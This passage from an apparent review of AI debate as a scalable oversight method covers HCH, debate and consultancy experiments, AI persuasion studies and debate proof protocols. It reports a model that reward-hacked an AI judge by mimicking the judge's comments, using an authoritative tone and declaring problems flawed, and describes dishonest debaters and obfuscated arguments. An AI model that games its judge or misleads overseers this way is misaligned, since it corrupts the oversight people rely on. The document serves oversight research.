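Because Cliff forgets each question before he sees the next, he can't use up his allowance on whichever answers turn out to matter. But he must work out a consistent policy before the debate begins, which may be very hard. Building the policy gradually is also difficult, because the human may face the same question in different branches of the argument.

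A reader asked how anyone could set ε when there are no known answers to compare with. One suggestion was to measure how often people's ordinary answers differ from those of larger, more expert teams with more time, but this would miss any mistake that the experts share. Another was to raise ε until the system can no longer make useful progress, then lower it slightly, though its proposer said this "isn't amazing". This method finds how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, which may be less than people actually make.

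### Instincts, philosophy and copies with an hour to think

Wei Dai, who had defended HCH against Wentworth's comparison with real organisations, also had doubts about human judgment. He asked AI researchers to think of a person as a badly designed AI that nobody understands and has passed safety tests only in a narrow range of situations. Powerful AIs could take people far outside that range. An AI that faithfully serves its users might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas could develop.

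In one of Dai's examples, you discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you switch it off? Does it matter whether you save the game first, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy? Dai sees little reason to trust human instincts here, because they developed without such cases. Leaving the game on isn't automatically safe either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

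Dai thought explicit reasoning might eventually lead to correct judgments if people had enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. In the shorter run it is often wrong, and some false arguments may be extremely persuasive. The commenter cousin_it, who had worried about strange fixed points in HCH, trusted instinct more. If a grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that this is wrong is a valuable safeguard. Dai later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other.

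Both checks may be weaker in HCH. A copy who has an hour to decide whether step 14 of an argument follows from step 13 may not know that step 40 recommends a massacre, so she feels no horror. The copy at the top sees the recommendation but can't re-examine the reasoning behind it in her hour. She can reject it on instinct, but then she would also reject sound conclusions that feel wrong.

Dai also worried that AI would speed up some kinds of thinking more than others. He described this using the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and allows more alternation between "there exists" and "for all" at each level. Alignment methods might mostly help with problems like those at the lower levels, while progress in philosophy might be more like the higher levels or lie outside the hierarchy. As a toy example, he imagined an AI that serves its users perfectly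 but is much better at designing nuclear weapons than at anything else. It would make the world worse even if nobody wanted nuclear weapons, because several countries could use it. Debate could have a similar effect if a judge can check a weapon's design in a few exchanges but can't settle a moral argument however long the debate runs.

Christiano answered that people have two roles in amplification. They help train the AI's reasoning, and they are the users whose wishes the AI later tries to serve. Researchers can select and train supervisors for the first role, but they can't replace the users, so for them he suggested studying how people deliberate well and what corrupts their values. He also wanted AIs that are good at helping people work out what they want, and institutions and default settings that protect people from manipulation. He thought AI systems would eventually do most of this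 work, but that a lot of damage could happen before then. He in effect conceded much of Dai's point, because even a well-trained AI may leave its users' mistakes in place.

They also discussed whether an AI should defer to idealised people living somewhere safe. Shah pointed out that such people might lack important experience. The writer Christopher Hitchens had considered waterboarding acceptable until he let someone do it to him. Christiano replied that an idealised person could choose to have any experience she thought would improve her views, and Shah withdrew the objection. But this reply works better for a person with unlimited time than for a copy in HCH. The copy has only an hour, so she can read a report about living in poverty for a year but can't live that way for a year herself.

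### When the world can correct the verdict

These doubts have different consequences for questions of fact and questions of value. Suppose a judge would conclude after long reflection that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, but a debate persuades her that it will fail at 30. Engineers can load the bridge to find out which answer is right. On such factual questions, the reflective verdict is only a prediction that may turn out false, and a test can show that another answer is better than the one human reasoning would reach.

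Irving and Askell note that philosophers disagree about whether some actions are good regardless of what people think of them, and that in any case nobody can currently train an AI on that kind of goodness. If it exists, a debate might reach a better moral answer than the judge's most careful reflection, but we would have no independent way of telling. If it doesn't exist, her reflective verdict may be the only standard, and a debate could improve only on what she thinks now.

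Most practical questions involve both facts and values. How many families need homes, what the city promised and whether there is another site are matters of fact. A debater who finds an empty railway yard that nobody had considered could change the judge's verdict without changing her values. Debate could therefore take her well beyond her own reasoning on a moral question, as long as her uncertainty is mainly about the facts.

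Researchers can also test some value judgments without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving some applicants names that sounded White and others names that sounded African American. Employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical résumés. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore test whether a few rounds of debate reduce its influence. Reversing the order of the arguments about the cemetery is a similar test. A judge could pass both tests and still have terrible values, for instance if she ignored every applicant's name and every promise the city had made.

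## 2022–2026: Experiments on whether debate takes judges past their own reasoning

Experiments like the one with the résumés can expose a judge's bias, but they can't show how far debate extends her ability. To measure that, researchers need questions with known answers and debaters who have an advantage over the judge. The debaters may *know* more than she does, for instance because they have read a text she can't see, or they may *reason* better about facts that everyone has.

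Most experiments since 2022 have used a text that only the debaters can see, which is easy to arrange. If debate helps in such an experiment, it shows that a judge can get information out of experts who may be lying, but not that she can go beyond her own reasoning, because she could have reached the same answer by reading the text herself. Testing whether debate exceeds the reflection ceiling requires debaters who reason better than the judge.

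### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Researchers usually take their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, including science-fiction stories that take around half an hour to read. On the hard questions, readers with unlimited time find the right answer, but most readers given only 45 seconds don't.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a story to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. These arguments didn't help other people who could only skim the story. The team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges had five minutes for each judgment and could look things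 up in the story. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations but no arguments, and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments as well, which is not a significant difference. Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result, because raters gave the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge altogether. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team, and they could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Each judge tried to maximise her score,

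log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she finally gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she asks for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who reaches 90% after three extra rounds scores about −0.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between humans but −1.24 in consultancies with humans, so the average judge would have done better to skip the consultancy and say 50%.

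In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with language models as the experts.

| Experts and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
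| Khan and colleagues: model experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: model experts, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate did much better than the judge alone in every row, but it never beat reading the story. This is what we would expect if debate passes on only some of the story's information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, noticed that in Khan and colleagues' data, judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments, and extra rounds of debate made no difference. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotations. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, Bowman (2023) pointed out that a long enough debate would quote the entire story, and the judge could then read it and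 ignore the debaters.

The simple explanation for GPT-4's results in 2023 is that it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges accepted a wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for it but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did, so an opponent had little to expose. GPT-4 also kept repeating the same quotations.

By 2024 models had improved enough for Khan and colleagues to test what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, a score used in chess to predict who will win. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge wrong more often.

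This trend is the most encouraging result in the older experiments, because the case for debate depends on what happens as debaters approach optimal play. Khan and colleagues called it only weak evidence about optimal play, which seems right. When human judges made mistakes, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so these debaters were far from optimal. The trend also comes from a task in which a dishonest debater can't invent evidence, because the judge trusts only quotations that the software has verified.

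### When the debaters reason better

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the main early test of debate with a gap in reasoning ability between debaters and judge. They used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could see. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge and had no article, so debaters and judge had the same information. The last combined text and images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

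| Judge | Hidden article: debate compared with the judge alone | No article: debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Here *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The results for the middle two judges are the most informative, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate clearly helped those two when there was a hidden article, and helped a little or not at all when there wasn't. Judges who could read the article themselves did best.

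Debate did beat consultancy on the questions without an article, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned to argue for a falsehood half the time. An unreliable adviser can be quite useful when it isn't forced to lie. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions. People using the assistant did substantially better than either did alone, even though no opponent corrected the assistant.

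Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested what happens when an expert model can choose its side. On the questions without an article, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. When it chose wrongly, judges noticed much more often in a debate than in a consultancy, but in a debate they also trusted it a bit less when it was right. This may be a good tradeoff for training, because a judge who approves whatever the model already believes will reinforce its mistakes.

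The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which their strongest judge got a logic puzzle wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often despite the losing debater correctly pointing out the flaw in the other side's argument. Better debaters might not have changed these verdicts, but having the judge recheck the logic might have. In these cases debate didn't even reach the verdict the judge would have endorsed after a little more thought.

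They also examined 12 mistakes on questions about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked the interpretation that suited its answer, much as debaters had done in OpenAI's physics debates.

The weak results may not show how well debate can work. Developers train models to answer questions but hardly ever to judge debates. They also train models to be honest, which may handicap whichever debater has to lie. The models tested are also several generations old. A judge in 2026 may be much better at following an argument, though its debaters will also be better at constructing misleading ones.

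Later studies examined this kind of gap more closely. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), researchers had stronger models argue about 100 school mathematics problems before a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. They ran the one-sided methods once for each side and compared the model's scores. This comparison is closer to the theoretical question than the judge's accuracy is, because it shows whether a model scores higher when it defends the truth.

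*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concerns training more directly. The researchers asked whether a weak judge gives better rewards to a stronger model after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing only the answer, and concluded that it does. They also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested several oversight methods in four games. At a given gap in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. Khan and colleagues had found that accuracy on QuALITY rose with the strength of the debaters. The two studies measured different things, so they don't strictly conflict, but the trend on QuALITY may not hold elsewhere.

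### Human judges who already have an opinion

A judge who has never read a story has no reason to favour either answer. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People usually come to important questions with firmer views, and until 2025 there was little evidence on whether debate works when they do.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single AI adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest among people who started with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. When the consultant disagreed with their initial belief,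 their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, so a single adviser could talk people out of mostly correct views.

An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger improvement. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), and consultancy again made no significant difference. The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the *p*-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is not evidence of a benefit. Weaker AI judges did not improve as people did. Khan and colleagues had also found human judges more accurate than models, which suggests that experiments with model judges may understate how much debate can help people.

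These two studies are probably the best current evidence that debate takes people beyond their first opinion. Both compare a judge with herself a short time earlier, so they measure improvement over her unaided judgment. With a week and a good library, she might also have corrected her views on COVID-19 without a debate.

### Debaters that train against each other

Most of the experiments above asked existing models to debate, but training could produce strategies that no prompt would bring out.

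Bowman described an early attempt at Anthropic in his 2023 talk. The debaters were versions of the company's model Claude 2, and each wrote one long argument about a QuALITY story. The judge was another version, trained on debates with known answers. Reinforcement learning and picking the most convincing of several drafts raised the debaters' Elo rating by about 100 points, which on the usual scale means winning about 64% of debates against their earlier versions. The judge's accuracy also rose but remained modest. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) later used QuALITY in experiments that evolved debate strategies.

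*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is the most relevant recent experiment. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, and reward hacking means earning high rewards without doing the task well. A model called Alice learned to solve problems. When Alice trained alone, it learned to fool the judge by writing comments that looked like the judge's own, adopting an authoritative tone, relying on mathematical shortcuts, and declaring that a problem was flawed. Its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell as training continued.

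The researchers then added Bob, a critic that in one version could write at most 100 words. Alice now took longer to reach its best accuracy, partly because the researchers had slowed the learning to keep the two models stable, but its accuracy then held instead of declining. This supports a central part of the case for debate, that an opponent makes exploiting the judge's weaknesses less rewarding. Debate usefully preserved performance that the judge could already reward, but the result doesn't show that it helped the judge recognise solutions that were previously beyond it.

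### Persuasion without an opponent

If AI systems become extremely persuasive, they might win a human judge's approval for almost anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this worry. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, in which an AI or a human tried to persuade someone. In the first three, the persuader tried to change the person's attitude to a British policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

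The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters still fell short after being coached with the AI that had beaten them. In the last experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

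The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

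These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate. Nobody was there to point out false claims, and the person hearing 37 claims had no practical way to check them. The experiments therefore support one premise of debate, that people need help to judge a fluent adviser. They don't show how a judge would respond if an equally fluent AI argued the other side. Both debaters would then have the same command of information, and the value of debate would depend on whether this helps the debater defending the truth more than the one defending a lie. Experiments on policy questions can't settle this because those questions have no answer key.

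The experiments give a reason to take word limits seriously. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per argument, partly because model judges tend to favour longer arguments. Without a limit, a debater might make so many claims that its opponent could answer only a few. If the judge counts unanswered claims as true, that debater could win even when its opponent is more accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the opinions people gave straight after a conversation mostly didn't last. We can't call their later opinions more reflective, though, because they may have forgotten what they had heard.

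### Producing an answer and checking one

Experiments with debate have rarely isolated the gap between finding an answer and checking one, but mathematics offers clear examples of it.

Suppose an AI multiplies two 100-by-100 grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes a million multiplications. A faster check, named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and compares the results. This takes about 30,000 steps and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks miss a wrong product at most 1 time in 32.

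Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use this method in a theory of how someone can verify an argument she couldn't have produced. Their reader questions a single AI, with no opponent, and accepts a claim once it has passed enough checks. Each extra check makes her less likely to accept a false claim, but it also gives her another chance to reject a true one because she is tired. They prove that under some conditions, several small checks can be reliable when one large check requiring the same total effort would not be. But in their example with grids, they assumed how demanding each step is for a person, and no people took part in their tests.

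Machine-written mathematics is a natural test of the same idea. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. If an AI writes a proof that mathematicians had been unable to find and a proof assistant accepts it, people have good reason to endorse something they failed to produce. This is evidence of a gap between finding and checking. A manuscript in ordinary mathematical prose isn't evidence of this gap until experts have checked it. Until then, we know only that the AI can produce something that looks like a proof, and it could be an obfuscated argument.

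Even a formal proof needs some human judgment, because the formal statement may not match the intended theorem. Zhang and colleagues mention this risk for systems that translate informal proofs. Checking that the statement matches is a much smaller task than checking the proof, which is why mathematics suits this kind of oversight so well. In a debate about whether to build a bridge, no proof assistant can check the arguments, so the judge has to check them herself.

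### Why nobody has measured optimal play or a reflective verdict

To call the debaters' play optimal, we would have to know that neither debater could do better with another strategy. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never discovered. If so, their judges' 84% accuracy partly reflects the dishonest debaters' lack of skill. Kenton and colleagues write that they care about the equilibria that training would produce, and that prompting models to debate gives little evidence about them.

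Training brings researchers closer to an equilibrium, but it is hard to know when to stop. If Alice and Bob each keep winning half of their debates, they may have reached an equilibrium, or they may be improving at the same rate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* addressed this by pairing each version of one player with slightly earlier and slightly later versions of the other. If a later Bob does better against the same Alice, Bob is still learning.

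When these differences disappear, learning has roughly stabilised, but the players may not be at an equilibrium, because both could have missed a strategy that neither has any reason to try. Researchers could freeze Alice and train many new opponents to defeat it, and each opponent that failed would make it more plausible that Alice is hard to beat. But they could never try every possible text, and the texts that matter most may be rare arguments that happen to fool people. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits came close to optimal play only because its debaters chose among pixels.

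The reflective verdict is also missing, because researchers score judges against an answer key. This measures whether a judge was right, but not what she would have concluded after long thought. Michael and colleagues even asked their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. A judge could do that well while believing, after careful reading, that the writer was wrong.

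No one has measured the reflective verdict. To do so, researchers would have to give the same kind of judge weeks or months with a question, access to everything she might want to read, and no debaters. They would then compare her conclusion with a debate's outcome and ask whether she accepts the debate's answer after examining it. Even a year of work would only approximate the unlimited reflection in HCH, and her conclusion might still depend on what she happened to read first. Bowman also raised the possibility that people have blind spots that no amount of training removes, though he didn't think there was good evidence either way.

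Researchers can score a debate when they already know the answer, but questions with known answers usually lie within reach of human reasoning. For questions beyond that reach, they would need another check, such as a formal proof or a prediction that comes true, to tell whether debate had gone further than the judge could alone or had only persuaded her that it had.

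## 2023–2026: Proofs for debaters with limited computation

If its assumptions hold, a proof shows what the rules of debate guarantee for every question of a certain kind, including questions whose answers nobody knows. The PSPACE theorem of 2018 gave such a guarantee, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments showed how much depended on that assumption. Since 2023, researchers have looked for proofs about debaters that someone could build.

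### Reflection as a long computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model careful reflection as a computation with two parts. *M* is a set of instructions, which can be in ordinary language. *O* is the human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers small questions as the human would. *M* runs for *T* steps and queries *O* at some of them. They define the right answer as *M*'s output after all *T* steps, with *O*'s answers.

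In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Her instructions are to collect the studies, drop any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment, so *M* sends that question to *O*. She could carry out the plan herself, but a large literature might take her months.

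Doubly-efficient debate checks the result with much less human work. It is efficient for the honest debater, who needs little more computation than *M*, and for the judge, who needs far less. The honest debater must win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

### The protocol on five studies

Suppose the instructions are to drop flawed studies and answer "yes" if more than half of the rest found a benefit.

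1. Alice gives her answer and writes out every step of *M*, including what a human would say wherever *M* asks for a judgment.
2. Bob works through *M* himself. If one of Alice's lines is wrong, he points to it and to the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge checks that line against those earlier lines and ignores everything else. Alice wins if the line is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

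| Study | Found a benefit? | Clear flaw, according to Alice | Clear flaw, according to a human | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | No | No | No | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Alice answers "yes" because she counts a benefit in two of three studies. The right answer is "no", and she got it wrong by dropping study 3. Bob points to the line where she dropped it, the judge reads study 3 and finds no clear flaw, and Bob wins. If Alice had instead added up wrongly, Bob would have pointed to the sum. Even with 5,000 studies, the judge would read only one.

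Alice can't use an obfuscated argument here, because the rules make her write out every step at a level a human could judge, and Bob can check them all. This means more work for the debaters. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps that each expand into 1,000 smaller ones, they have to handle all one million of the smaller steps, although the human judges only one.

The debaters use what they have learned about human judgment to predict what real people would say about each study. Only the judge's final check takes a person's time. After training, the debate still runs, but without a human, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

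### When people's answers vary

Two careful readers may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so in a second version of the protocol Alice states a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a human would call the study flawed. The debaters then toss a weighted coin together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43, which is below 0.75, so they record "flawed" in the transcript. Neither debater can bias the result as long as the other chooses at random.

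If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people the question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

Alice might shift every probability by an amount too small to detect, and over a long computation these errors could change the answer. The proof therefore limits how sensitive *M* can be. If no probability in *O*'s answers moves by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must move by less than *K*δ for some number *K*. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the outcome more reliable.

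The number of human judgments grows with *K*² and not with the length of *M*, but it can still be large. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million answers when Bob objects. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

### What this reaches, compared with HCH

Alice can also supply the plan. If she is asked only whether caffeine helps students learn, she proposes a method, justifies each part and carries it out. In that case, *M* is the instruction to check every step of the justification and then follow the plan. The protocol therefore covers problems whose solutions are hard to find, as long as a person could verify a solution with enough reflection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main condition on the debaters is that they can write out reasoning that careful human analysis could have judged correct.

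This puts debate above the reflection ceiling, because the judge might never have thought of the plan. Debate is still limited by the endorsement ceiling, because "correct" means whatever follows from the human's own answers. If people would wrongly dismiss study 3, "yes" counts as correct, and Bob loses by telling the truth. Random disagreement among judges does little harm, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

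The theorem also implies that debate converges to HCH if the debaters can write out the whole tree and predict Hugh at every point in it. Let *M* be the instructions for running the 11,111-hour tree, and let *O* give the subquestions Hugh would ask and the conclusions he would draw from the answers. Alice writes out the work of all 11,111 copies. Bob points to something Hugh wouldn't have written, and the real Hugh spends up to an hour checking it. If Hugh always responds to the same question in the same way, optimal play gives exactly the tree's answer.

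If Alice also chooses the subquestions, the target becomes Harth's version of HCH, in which every copy learns the best way to split her question. Both targets are finite, but a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies is too large to write out, so this theorem doesn't cover it.

The protocol also leaves out some things an AI may know. An AI might recognise a promising drug because it has seen millions of molecules, without being able to write down reasons a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such cases as an open problem.

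### Why the human has to stay a black box

Complexity theorists proved around 1990 that a weak checker can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover. Those proofs can't replace the second debater when the computation relies on human judgment, because they need the computation's code. They turn the computation into arithmetic and require its value at points that don't correspond to any real input. For example, we can ask a person whether study 3 or study 4 is flawed, but not about a point between them.

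A result *relativises* if it still holds when the computation can consult any black box. The single-prover theorem for PSPACE doesn't relativise, but the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE does. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues quote a 2025 statement by the UK AISI team that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They add that we don't know what abilities future AI systems will have, which is another reason to want guarantees that hold for any black box.

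Suppose an AI claims that a lawyer would find nothing harmful in a million passages of contracts, but one passage is harmful. A judge who shows the lawyer 100 random passages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Questioning the AI more cleverly won't help, because it can answer just as an honest system would if every passage were harmless. An honest opponent who knows which passage is harmful can point to it.

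### Betting on the subclaims

Doubly-efficient debate gives up the main attraction of the 2018 proposal, which was that debaters could follow one line through a huge argument without writing out the rest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is an attempt to recover it. The main theorem in the 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error. This account follows the corrected version of July 2026.

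Alice is now the *prover*, who splits her argument into parts. Bob is the *estimator*, who only says how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the false one.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for combining them.
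4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. On average, Alice gains the difference between the new number and the old one if she predicted its direction, and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 with it. At the bottom, a human judges the last subclaim, which settles the final bet.

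Alice also receives a small opening reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate. The game is zero-sum. Each bet is worth more than the one before by a factor of ρ, which depends on how easily small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. The bridge can carry that load only if its steel and foundations are both sound, so ρ is 2. The opening reward is a quarter of the probability Bob gives to Alice's answer, the bet on the split counts half, and the last bet counts in full.

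| Bob's strategy | Bridge | Steel | Foundations | Opening reward | Bet on the split | Last bet | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lies, then tells the truth | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Keeps lying consistently | 20% | 60% | 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In the second row, Bob's estimate for the bridge jumps from 20% to 100%, as Alice predicted. In the third row, he keeps his story consistent by saying that one of the two parts is probably defective, but the human then finds that the steel is sound. Bob loses more with either lie than he would by telling the truth. Spreading his doubt over two parts made each estimate wrong by only 40 points instead of 80, but the last bet counts double, which makes up for the smaller error.

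Now suppose Alice is lying, and her argument has five steps that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each step has an 80% chance of being true, but that there is no chance all five are. If Alice picks a step and bets that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 if the step is true and loses 0.8 if it is false. The step is true four times in five, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which step was false, and he would have lost 80% of the time.

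### What the theorem guarantees

A decomposition is ρ-*stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most probability ρε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all *q* of its subclaims, ρ equals *q*. A majority vote can have a much smaller ρ. If two-thirds of a large set of trials favour a drug, reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable trials, so ρ is 4 however many trials there are.

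The theorem has two parts, where *d* is the number of times that Alice splits a claim:

- If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her decomposition is stable, she can earn on average at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation can hold her average reward to her chance of answering correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error.

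If training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as possible to Alice's strategy, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. We may also be able to tell whether training has worked, because her average reward will fall below a known level if it hasn't.

The second part doesn't require stability. An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments loses just as a liar would, because the protocol can't distinguish the two. So instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept more false answers.

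Bob may need a lot of extra computation, because he needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The theorem's bound grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice must split each claim into only a few subclaims.

The proof also doesn't give a way to train Bob; it only shows that a good Bob exists. It starts with equal probabilities, corrects them whenever Alice could profit from an error, and shows that the corrections soon end. But each correction requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure on the questions we care about.

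### A simpler protocol, and a limit on all of them

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. Suppose Alice claims that most of nine papers support a method, and names six that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most four support it, so at least two of her six claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the six at random, he has at least a 1 in 3 chance of picking a false one.

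If Alice had said that five papers support the method, one false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it would be only 1 in 5. The rules therefore limit ρ. With a limit of 3, Alice may rely on six papers out of nine but loses immediately if she relies on five. For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob solves a standard optimisation problem to calculate how sensitive the result is and how often to pick each subclaim.

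Alice then splits the claim that Bob picked, and the debate continues until a human can judge a claim directly. If her first answer was false, the human reaches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 3 and *d* = 4 levels, that is 1 in 81, whereas the full tree has 6,561 claims at the bottom. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar. About 240 repetitions give a 95% chance of seeing one.

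This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, the guarantee holds for every question, not only on average. Second, each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does, whereas in the older protocol Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The second improvement should make training easier, because Bob no longer has to keep adjusting to a changing opponent.

The same work also proves that if even the best decomposition has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, and every question at the bottom is different, then any protocol that treats the human as a black box needs a number of human answers proportional to ρ^*d*. This count includes both the answers the judge requests and those an honest Bob gets by consulting the oracle. In the example with four levels, a protocol needs at least 65 answers to be right 90% of the time.

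Better rules alone can't get around this limit. A stronger protocol would need to use information about human judgment beyond its answers to particular questions, as the classical proofs use a program's code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment, but doesn't rule out a weaker assumption.

### Verification without an honest opponent

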